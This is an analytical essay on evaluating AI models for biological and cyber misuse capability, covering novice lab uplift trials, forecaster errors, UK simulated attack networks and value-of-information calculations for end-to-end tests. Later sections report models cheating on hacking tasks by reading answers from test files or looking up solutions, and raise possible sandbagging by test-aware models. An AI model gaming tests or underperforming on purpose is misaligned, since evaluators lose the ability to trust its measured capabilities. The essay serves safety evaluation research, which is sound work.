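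Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding or multi-step task each, either with or without AI. Across the eight sets of tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

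Results from people using a model are better evidence about misuse than the model's own score, because they reflect how much help a person can get out of it. Some of the model's ability is lost in the process. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Refusals were not the main reason for the gap, since about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

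AI made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design problem, where novices averaged 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers suspect they made the problem easier for everyone by handing out the key scientific paper. Few people did the written questions, so the exact size of the overall gain is uncertain, and no one did any laboratory work. An evaluator who sees a gain of this kind should raise the estimate of what a novice could achieve in a laboratory, but by much less than fourfold, because Active Site found no significant gain there with models of the same generation.

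OpenAI has started using another intermediate design, in which the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, in simulation, and plan how to check the results. This covers hand-offs between steps but doesn't measure how well a novice would do the physical work.

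### How far the forecasters missed

Before Active Site had the results of its trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of novices in each arm would complete all three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

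| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The typical forecaster expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it, by a margin that could easily be chance. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, made the worst predictions, though there were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

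The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

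The forecasters responded only modestly to a large surprise. This is reasonable, because one laboratory trial with 2025 models settles only part of the question about 2028, and many other things affect the risk of an outbreak. But they expected their median estimate to rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The respondents and the conditions they considered differed between the two surveys, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that experts treated success on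 component tests as stronger evidence of danger than Righetti's argument justifies.

### How wide an honest prior should be

The size of the forecasters' error gives a rough idea of how far to trust a prediction about a whole chain. In odds, the median forecast for the AI group was about seven times too high. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 times too high, and the virologists' was 12 times.

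Suppose an evaluator uses component results to estimate a 30% probability of capability. If the odds could be off by a factor of seven in either direction, the probability could range from 6% to 75%. With an action threshold of 10%, the range would include the threshold for any best guess between about 2% and 44%. If the evaluator were as good as the superforecasters, the range would include it for best guesses between 3% and 28%.

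This rule of thumb comes from one trial, and the forecasters were predicting the share of novices who would succeed rather than the probability that a model meets a capability threshold. Most of their forecasts were too high, but shifting every estimate down instead of widening the range would be risky. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on question sets have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, and some of what held novices back in 2025 was bad advice that newer models don't give.

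Agreement among experts is a poor guide to how wide an uncertainty range should be. After seeing the results and one another's answers, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of their answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11% and the middle half ran from 8% to 15%. Those ranges measure how much the forecasters' best guesses differed, and each forecaster could have been much less certain than the ranges suggest. People who have just read the same surprising result will tend to agree, whether or not they know much about the next model.

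### Setting the prior

An evaluation team could set its prior as follows.

1. Define "capable" as a success rate for a particular kind of user, with a stated number of attempts, amount of time and set of tools.
2. List the steps in the chain and mark the ones the battery did not cover, including the decisions between steps.
3. Calculate the completion rate at least twice, once with no retries and low rates for the untested steps, and once with retries and alternative routes.
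4. Ask several people separately for a best guess and a low and high figure for the probability that the model is capable. At least one should have a good forecasting record. Let them see one another's reasons and revise, but keep the first answers.
5. Write down the assumptions behind each range, and what each person expects an end-to-end run to find.

The team can check its assumptions about retries and hand-offs on harmless tasks. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on the parts of a task that involved measuring and arranging blocks, used those scores to predict performance on the whole task, and compared the prediction with their actual performance. The gap between predicted and actual performance on blocks may not carry over to biology, but it is better than an unsupported guess. The written predictions in step 5 can also help the team interpret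 the results later. Righetti found that recorded forecasts made the Active Site result much easier to interpret, because everyone could see who had been surprised and by how much.

Finally, the team compares the range with *p\**. Suppose the range in the running example is 4% to 35%. The action threshold of 10% lies inside it, so reasonable team members could recommend opposite decisions based on the same component results. If the developer had to decide immediately, it would need a single probability, and the natural choice is the average of the team's probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one seems. Using the top of the range "to be safe" would count the harm twice, because the low action threshold already accounts for it.

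If the whole range were above 10%, everyone would agree on stronger safeguards for now, but more testing could still be worthwhile. With the error rates in the running example, a "not capable" result from an end-to-end run would lower a 20% prior to 5%, which is low enough to reverse the decision.

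## Estimating how often an end-to-end run misleads

A "not capable" result lowers a 20% prior to 5% only if the end-to-end run's error rates are as low as the running example assumes. Those rates are hard to observe because evaluators seldom learn whether a model they cleared was capable. But they can calculate how often chance alone would produce a wrong result, then allow for flaws in the set-up. The most useful evidence comes from a laboratory trial with novices and from simulated computer networks that the UK government built for AI models to attack.

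### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports in full, ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to also use the leading AI models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves the techniques. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

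Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from scratch: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

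AI looks more helpful in the results for single tasks, which appear in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
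| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The difference in cell culture came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). It became significant (P = 0.025) when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. This is suggestive, but with five independent comparisons and no real effect, at least one would reach the 5% level by chance 23% of the time.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. These results are not independent, because the same people go through successive steps and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead. When the researchers instead analysed how far each person got, they put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a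 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

### What the trial could have detected

A trial's *power*, or detection rate, is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. The researchers planned for 90% power, assuming that 40.4% of people would finish the core tasks with AI and 18.8% without. The forecasters expected 27% and 12%. At those rates, with the actual group sizes and the researchers' one-sided test, the trial would have found a significant difference about 70% of the time. Its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the test's significance level.

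So even if the forecasters had been right, the trial would have missed the effect three times in ten. A finding of "no significant difference" divides the odds of an effect that large by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, which lowers a 30% prior to 12%.

Far fewer people finished than planned, which weakened the test. Using the 6.6% success rate with the internet alone as a baseline, the researchers calculated that the test had about 36% power to detect an effect if AI doubles the odds of success, and 73% if it triples them.

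Calling the result "not significant" also leaves out some of the evidence. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI doubled the odds of success, we would expect about six of the nine to be in the AI group. The actual split is 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, and 6.1 times as likely as if it tripled them. The table gives the updated probability of each effect, starting from a 30% prior and assuming the only alternative is no effect.

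| True effect of AI on the odds of finishing | Power | Posterior after "not significant" | Posterior after the actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | 36% | 22% | 15% |
| Triples them | 73% | 11% | 7% |

For a developer with an action threshold of 10%, the trial results leave the estimated probability of danger above the threshold if a doubling counts as dangerous, but bring it below if only a tripling does.

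An evaluator should apply only a small part of these updates to a model released in late 2026, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The trial was also not a full end-to-end run. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the three tasks separately rather than as one project. Someone who completed all three could still have failed at the whole project.

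### The UK's simulated networks

In cybersecurity, the model can work alone, so testers can repeat an end-to-end run many times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this since early 2026 on The Last Ones, its company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next.

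An attempt normally ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Every model in the table had ten attempts with that budget.

| Model | Results published (2026) | Completions | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | about 22 |
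| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |

The April figures come from the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first report on Mythos Preview, and the May completions come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5's count has changed from the two completions in ten attempts reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The last two rows describe Chinese models with downloadable weights, which AISI tested for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and, with its American counterpart, CAISI, for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By then, the best American models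 were finishing six or seven attempts in ten.

Older models had less opportunity to show what they could do. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 attempts at that budget, but only five at 100 million.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, has seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed to complete it, but the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts.

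AISI then built harder networks. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results from the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. A model succeeds by recovering the stored password data of the main administrator account in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, included as a control, failed every time.

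### How many attempts are enough

The result of ten attempts depends a good deal on luck. If a model completes a network with probability *q* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one completion in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in thirty. Kimi K3 finished once in ten. If 10% is its true rate, a set of ten attempts would produce no completions 35% of the time, and AISI would then have had no direct evidence that the model could finish.

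A model can fail ten times in a row even if its success rate is not low. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate after ten failures is 26%. After thirty failures in a row, the limit falls to 9.5%.

Successes are uncertain in the same way. Three completions in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%. The rise from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance, since two equally able models would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer, because 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a rate of at least 78%.

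Evaluators must also decide how many completions count as a capable result. Suppose they call a model capable if it succeeds at least 10% of the time and want to avoid flagging one that succeeds only 2% of the time.

| Rule for a "capable" result | Detection rate for a 10% model | False-alarm rate for a 2% model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 completion in 10 attempts | 65% | 18% |
| At least 1 completion in 30 attempts | 96% | 45% |
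| At least 2 completions in 30 attempts | 82% | 12% |

If evaluators make more attempts but keep the same rule, they catch more of the capable models but also raise more false alarms. Requiring a second completion removes most of the extra false alarms and keeps much of the gain in detection. Whether the 2% model is harmless depends on how many attacks someone could launch with it.

These figures all assume attempts fail independently. But a bad prompt or a missing tool affects every attempt, so repeating the run thirty times will not reveal it.

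### Why a run can clear a capable model

The result of an end-to-end run can depend on the tools around the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap *harness*, the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work, then closed the gap. Anyone relying on the first ranking would have judged models safe when they needed only better software to succeed.

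Small token budgets have a similar effect. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and did the same on the sixth when the limit was removed. Even 100 million tokens may be too few for The Last Ones, where recent models were still making progress when they ran out.

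When people use the model, the result also depends on how well they use it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More practised users might have done better, but encouraging people to use AI more might not have changed the result, because heavy users were no more likely than light users to succeed at cell culture.

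A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognises a test and has some reason to hide its ability. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra was aware of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. A model can be aware of a test without underperforming, and one that completed Zero Energy 11 times was evidently not holding back much there. But a model that did hold back might do so on every attempt, so a long series of failures would not rule out deliberate underperformance.

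Evaluators often cannot tell which of these problems they have. When GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, AISI could not tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better harness might fix a planning problem, so a stall caused by poor planning is weaker evidence of safety than one caused by a lack of hacking skill.

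### Why a run can raise a false alarm

An undefended target makes an attack easier, but whether that causes a false alarm depends on what the evaluator concludes. The AI Security Institute concluded from the first Mythos Preview results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and the lack of defenders doesn't undermine that conclusion. A developer could raise a false alarm by treating the three completions in those results as proof that the model could break into a well-defended bank.

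Zero Energy only partly closes this gap. It had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other ways the test was easier than intended. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords, because it worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, so the network was not trivially easy, but the Astra models might have succeeded less often on the network AISI meant to build.

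One check is to try the models on a real system. AISI staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, and over two weeks they found and fixed several real problems. This shows that some of the skills carry over to real systems. It is weaker evidence about autonomous attacks, because specialists were directing the work and no defender was trying to stop them.

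Hints can also inflate a score. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on real web applications and simulated company networks. Given only a starting address, the model solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With hints, such as which pages were vulnerable or how the network was laid out, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. A test with such hints measures the threat fairly only if a real attacker would have the same information. The planted route in The Last Ones is also a slight hint, because it guarantees that some path exists.

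Models may also get the answer without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, studied 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating but did not stop it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found the same tendency in all five models it examined.

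These were component tests, but a model in an end-to-end run could take the same shortcuts if it had internet access or could reach the testing equipment. Looking up a solution demonstrates no hacking skill, while getting the answer out of the testing equipment may demonstrate a lot. Evaluators should therefore read the record of each success before deciding what that success shows.

### Putting a figure on *s* and *f*

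An evaluation team can estimate its chance of detecting a capable model by combining the effect of luck with its doubts about the set-up. Suppose it plans 30 attempts and will call the model capable if at least two succeed. If a capable model succeeds on 15% of attempts when the set-up works, the team has a 95% chance of detecting it. If the team also thinks there is a 15% chance that its prompts, tools or budget are too poor for a capable model to finish at all, the chance of detection falls to 81%.

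To estimate the false-alarm rate, suppose a typical model without the capability has a 1% chance of finishing on each attempt. It would finish at least twice in 30 attempts about 4% of the time. Undetected cheating or an unrealistically easy target might add about one percentage point. The two error rates are then close to the 0.80 and 0.05 in the running example.

The chance of a poor set-up is the hardest of these inputs to estimate, and it has a large effect. If it were 40% instead of 15%, the detection rate would be 57%, and a "not capable" result would lower a 20% prior only to just over 10%. The developer would then keep the stronger safeguards, so the result would not have changed its decision. The team can get some evidence by rerunning old failed runs with better tools and larger budgets and counting how many succeed. It can also include a model that has already completed a similar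 task. If that model fails, the set-up is probably at fault.

Some errors in *s* and *f* come from the choice of target, not from how the team runs the test. If the team tests only on an undefended network, it cannot learn how often a model would succeed against defenders, however many attempts it runs. It should then either define the capability more narrowly or raise *f* to account for models that would pass the test but fail in the real world.

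### What partial completion adds

A pass-or-fail score treats a model that nearly finished like one that never got started. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set but made meaningful progress on them. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones either, but completed half the steps on average. A developer that looked only at completions would have had little warning of the next model's success.

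When a few attempts succeed, the completed runs raise the average, so it overstates how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, but its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps across all ten attempts, but about 15 across its nine failures. The step at which failures cluster is often more useful than the average, because it shows the evaluator what a better model or tool would have to overcome.

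Partial progress can also change the decision. Suppose the evaluator in the running example records whether each failed run stalled early or late, using a hypothetical split between the two. The end-to-end run still flags 80% of capable models and 5% of the others.

| Result | Share of capable models | Share of other models | Posterior from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 80% | 5% | 80% |
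| Stalled late | 15% | 25% | 13% |
| Stalled early | 5% | 70% | 2% |

If the evaluator recorded only a failure, the posterior would be 5% and the developer would return to standard safeguards. Given that the run stalled late, the posterior is 13%, above the action threshold of 10%, so the developer should keep the stronger safeguards.

The evaluator needs to define a late stall in advance, or it will be tempted to choose a definition that supports the decision it already prefers. It should also be cautious about predicting success from progress. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at almost every step of DNA assembly, but fewer of its members completed it.

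## Calculating the value of an end-to-end run, and why it peaks near the threshold

Before paying for an end-to-end run, an evaluation team can calculate its value from a prior *p* and the error rates *s* and *f*. The prior is the team's probability after seeing the component results. The calculation is simplest when the run has only two possible results, "capable" and "not capable".

Regulators need a calculation like this too. Under EU law, when the regulator requires a developer to evaluate a model, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) call weighing an evaluation's information against its burden an open challenge in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. For a single, well-defined decision, the formulas below express both the value of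 the information and the burden in money.

### The loss with and without a run

Without a run, the developer chooses whichever action has the smaller expected loss, so

loss without a run = the smaller of *Hp* and *C*.

Now suppose the developer pays for a run and follows its result. The run misses a capable model with probability *p*(1 − *s*), and each miss costs *H*. It returns "capable", rightly or wrongly, with probability *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the developer then pays *C*. So

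loss with a run = *Hp*(1 − *s*) + *C*[*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

In the running example, the expected loss from misses is 200 × 0.2*p*, or 40*p*. The expected loss from safeguards is 20 × (0.8*p* + 0.05 − 0.05*p*), or 15*p* + 1. The total is 55*p* + 1.

The *expected value of sample information* is how much the run reduces the expected loss, before subtracting what the run itself costs. It has one formula on each side of the action threshold of 10%, because the developer's choice without a run is different:

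- Below 10%, the value is 200*p* − (55*p* + 1) = 145*p* − 1.
- Above 10%, the value is 20 − (55*p* + 1) = 19 − 55*p*.

If a formula gives a negative number, following the run's result would be worse than ignoring it. The developer can ignore it, so the value is zero. The run has positive value for priors between 0.7% and 34.5%, and its value peaks at 13.5 when the prior is exactly 10%.

The same formulas are standard in medicine. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write them in a form that shows where the value comes from:

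- Below the threshold, the value is *sp*(*H* − *C*) − *f*(1 − *p*)*C*.
- Above the threshold, the value is (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)*C* − (1 − *s*)*p*(*H* − *C*).

Below the threshold, the developer would use standard safeguards without the run, so the run saves 180 each time it catches a capable model and wastes 20 each time it raises a false alarm. Above the threshold, the developer would install the stronger safeguards without the run, so it saves 20 each time it clears a harmless model and loses 180 each time it clears a capable one.

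The *net value* is the run's value minus its total cost of 6. Below the threshold, the net value is 145*p* − 7, which reaches zero at *p* = 4.8%. Above the threshold, it is 13 − 55*p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 23.6%. The testing band therefore extends from 4.8% to 23.6%.

### Three models

Consider three models with priors of 1%, 12% and 60%.

| Prior | Posterior after "not capable" | Posterior after "capable" | Value before costs | Net value |
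|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.45 | −5.55 |
| 12% | 2.8% | 69% | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 24% | 96% | 0 | −6 |

Only the model at 12% justifies a run. The 12.4 can be derived by considering 1,000 such models, of which 120 are capable. Without runs, the developer would install stronger safeguards on all of them, at a cost of 20,000. With runs, it would install them only on the 96 capable models the runs detect and on 44 harmless ones, at a cost of 2,800. It would also release 24 capable models with standard safeguards, for an expected harm of 4,800. Runs therefore reduce the total from 20,000 to 7,600, a saving of 12.4 per model.

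The developer accepts some harm in return for this saving. It no longer pays for safeguards on 836 harmless models, but it leaves a fifth of the capable models unprotected, when before it protected all of them. People who find that trade unacceptable probably think *H* is larger than 200, and they can put their own figure into the formula.

A "capable" result would change the decision for the model at 1%, since it would raise the probability to 14%. But fewer than 6% of such runs would return that result, and most of those would be false positives.

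Even a perfect test would not be worth 6 for this model. The *expected value of perfect information* is the expected saving if the developer could learn the truth before deciding. The developer would then adopt stronger safeguards only if the model was capable, so its expected loss would be *pC*. At a prior of 1%, this reduces the expected loss from 2 to 0.2, a saving of 1.8. No test can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information, and the National Academies, in advice on assessing medical tests, suggest using this limit to set priorities. In the running example, where a test costs 6, the developer can rule out testing at any prior below 3.3% or above 70% without estimating *s* or *f*.

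The developer would learn a lot from a run on the model at 60%, but both possible posteriors are above 10%, so the developer would install the stronger safeguards either way. In *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, Allenbrand (2026) proves that a test has value only if at least one of its results would change the action.

A more accurate run could help with the 60% model, but not by much, because even perfect information would be worth only 8 and the run costs 6. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the run would have to detect more than 98.5% of capable models to be worth its cost.

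Mougan and colleagues define informational value as what an evaluation reveals about the risk it is meant to assess. This case also shows a difficulty with that definition. A run on the 60% model looks very informative by that measure, but a regulator could require the run and get a much better estimate of the risk without changing how the developer releases the model.

### Why the value peaks at the action threshold

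As long as *H* is larger than *C* and *s* is larger than *f*, the value of the run rises until *p* reaches *p\**, which is 10% in this example, and falls afterwards.

The proof uses the two formulas from Böttcher and Felder. Below *p\**, the value is *sp*(*H* − *C*) − *f*(1 − *p*)*C*. As *p* rises, the saving from catching capable models grows and the loss from false alarms shrinks, so the value rises. Above *p\**, the value is (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)*C* − (1 − *s*)*p*(*H* − *C*). As *p* rises, the saving from clearing harmless models shrinks and the loss from missing capable ones grows, so the value falls until it reaches zero.

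It remains to check that the two lines meet. At the threshold *p\*H* = *C*, and subtracting *p\*C* from both sides gives *p\**(*H* − *C*) = *C*(1 − *p\**). Putting this into either formula gives the same peak:

highest value of the run = *C*(1 − *p\**)(*s* − *f*).

In the example this is 20 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 13.5.

The same pattern holds beyond this example. In *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, Delquié (2008) showed under quite general conditions that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less the more strongly they prefer one. This is also true for cautious decision-makers, if the value is measured in terms of their own preferences. A developer that especially dreads a disaster would be indifferent at a probability below 10%, and the value of a run would peak there instead.

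An imperfect test is also worth the most relative to a perfect one at the point of indifference. Bickel (2008) proved this in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* for decisions where the uncertain quantity follows a bell curve. It also holds in the running example, where the run is worth 75% as much as perfect information at a prior of 10%, but only 25% as much at 1%.

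This run is worth nothing at a prior of 50%, even though the developer is most uncertain there. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a study of software that inspects X-ray images of welds. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is an engineering standard for risk.) Engineers could rely on the software, on human inspectors or on a mixture of the two. Perfect knowledge of the software's reliability was worth most, up to £5,107 for 100 images, for a type of flaw where the strategies had similar expected costs. It was worth nothing for welds with no flaw. The software still made mistakes on those welds, but knowing more about its reliability was not expected to change which strategy was best.

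### Cheap safeguards and expensive ones

No test can be worth more than the cost of the safeguards it might make unnecessary. By the formula for the peak, even a perfect test is worth at most *C*(1 − *p\**), which is less than *C*. The developer can always remove the harm by spending *C* on safeguards without testing, so it should never spend more than that to find out whether the harm is there.

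If safeguards are cheap, a developer with serious doubts about a model should apply them without doing an end-to-end run first. If *C* were 2 instead of 20, the action threshold would fall to 1%, and perfect information would never be worth more than 1.98. A run costing 6 would therefore not be justified at any prior, and the developer should install the safeguards on any model with more than a 1% chance of being capable. With the error rates in the example, no prior makes the run worthwhile if *C* is below about 8.3.

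Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The protections included classifiers that check prompts and answers as the model works, which Anthropic expected to add "only moderate compute overhead". It planned to keep testing and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

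Anthropic had other reasons as well, such as gaining experience with the protections before it needed them. The example does not show that the protections cost little, because Anthropic did not publish their total cost, which also included more than 100 security controls and some blocked legitimate requests. But this order of events makes sense whenever safeguards cost less than the tests and delay needed to avoid them. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra used about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored, so a test that could have made that monitoring unnecessary might have been worth a good deal.

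Testing is worth more when the precaution is expensive. If holding the model back, at a cost of 45, were the only alternative to a standard release, the action threshold would be 22.5%, the run would be worth up to 26.2, and its testing band would be 6.5% to 50%.

### Higher stakes

In the example, greater possible harm does not always mean that developers should test more, though people often assume it does. The table changes *H* and keeps everything else the same.

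| Harm *H* | Action threshold | Highest value of the run | Testing band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 9.0 | 28% to 52% |
| 200 | 10% | 13.5 | 4.8% to 23.6% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 14.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 14.9 | 0.4% to 3.1% |

Greater harm moves the testing band toward lower probabilities but barely raises the peak, which cannot exceed *C*(*s* − *f*), or 15. When *H* is 2,000, the model with a prior of 1% becomes the most worth testing. The model at 12% no longer needs a run, because the developer should install the stronger safeguards whatever the result.

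So an evaluator who believes the stakes are very high should spend more on testing models that look probably safe and stop doing end-to-end runs on models that look moderately dangerous. The band also gets narrower in percentage points, so it is harder to tell whether a model is inside it. Few teams could reliably distinguish a prior of 0.3% from one of 3%.

### Near in probability, not in score

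The claim that end-to-end runs matter most near a threshold is common in the AI industry. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how the group's members decide whether a model that improves on earlier ones needs further assessment. They mainly consider how close the model might be to a threshold of concern and how well automated test scores predict real-world ability. If a model seems far from the threshold, a modest rise in its scores may not call for closer study.

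As with OpenAI's deep dives, this is right if "close" refers to the probability that a model has the capability, but it can be badly wrong if "close" refers to the model's score. For example, a team might use an ability scale on which the capability threshold is 100, and its uncertainty about each model might follow a bell curve.

| Best estimate of ability | Standard deviation | Probability of exceeding 100 | Value of the run before costs |
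|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 101 | 10 | 54% | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 16% | 10.3 |

A run costing 6 is worthwhile only for the model furthest from the capability threshold. With an action threshold of 10%, the run is worth most when the best estimate of the model's ability is 1.28 standard deviations below the capability threshold, and it is worth its cost when the estimate is between 0.72 and 1.66 standard deviations below. A model estimated to be exactly at the capability threshold has a 50% chance of being capable, so the developer should install the safeguards without a run.

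The Forum's second factor, how well scores predict real ability, partly accounts for this, because poor prediction means a wide bell curve. The Forum also notes that developers may lean toward further assessment because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. That is a good reason to test a model that would otherwise be released with standard safeguards. The advice is less helpful for a model that looks dangerous, because if the model would get stronger safeguards anyway, skipping the run doesn't leave anyone less protected.

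The Forum also says that if a model gets past every known bottleneck, developers may add precautionary safeguards or assess it further, for instance by simulating the threat from end to end. Developers can use the testing band to choose between these options. In the running example, a "capable" result from the component battery raises a 10% prior to 21%, which is inside the band, so an end-to-end run is worthwhile. It raises a 20% prior to 37%, which is above the band, so the developer should go straight to the safeguards.

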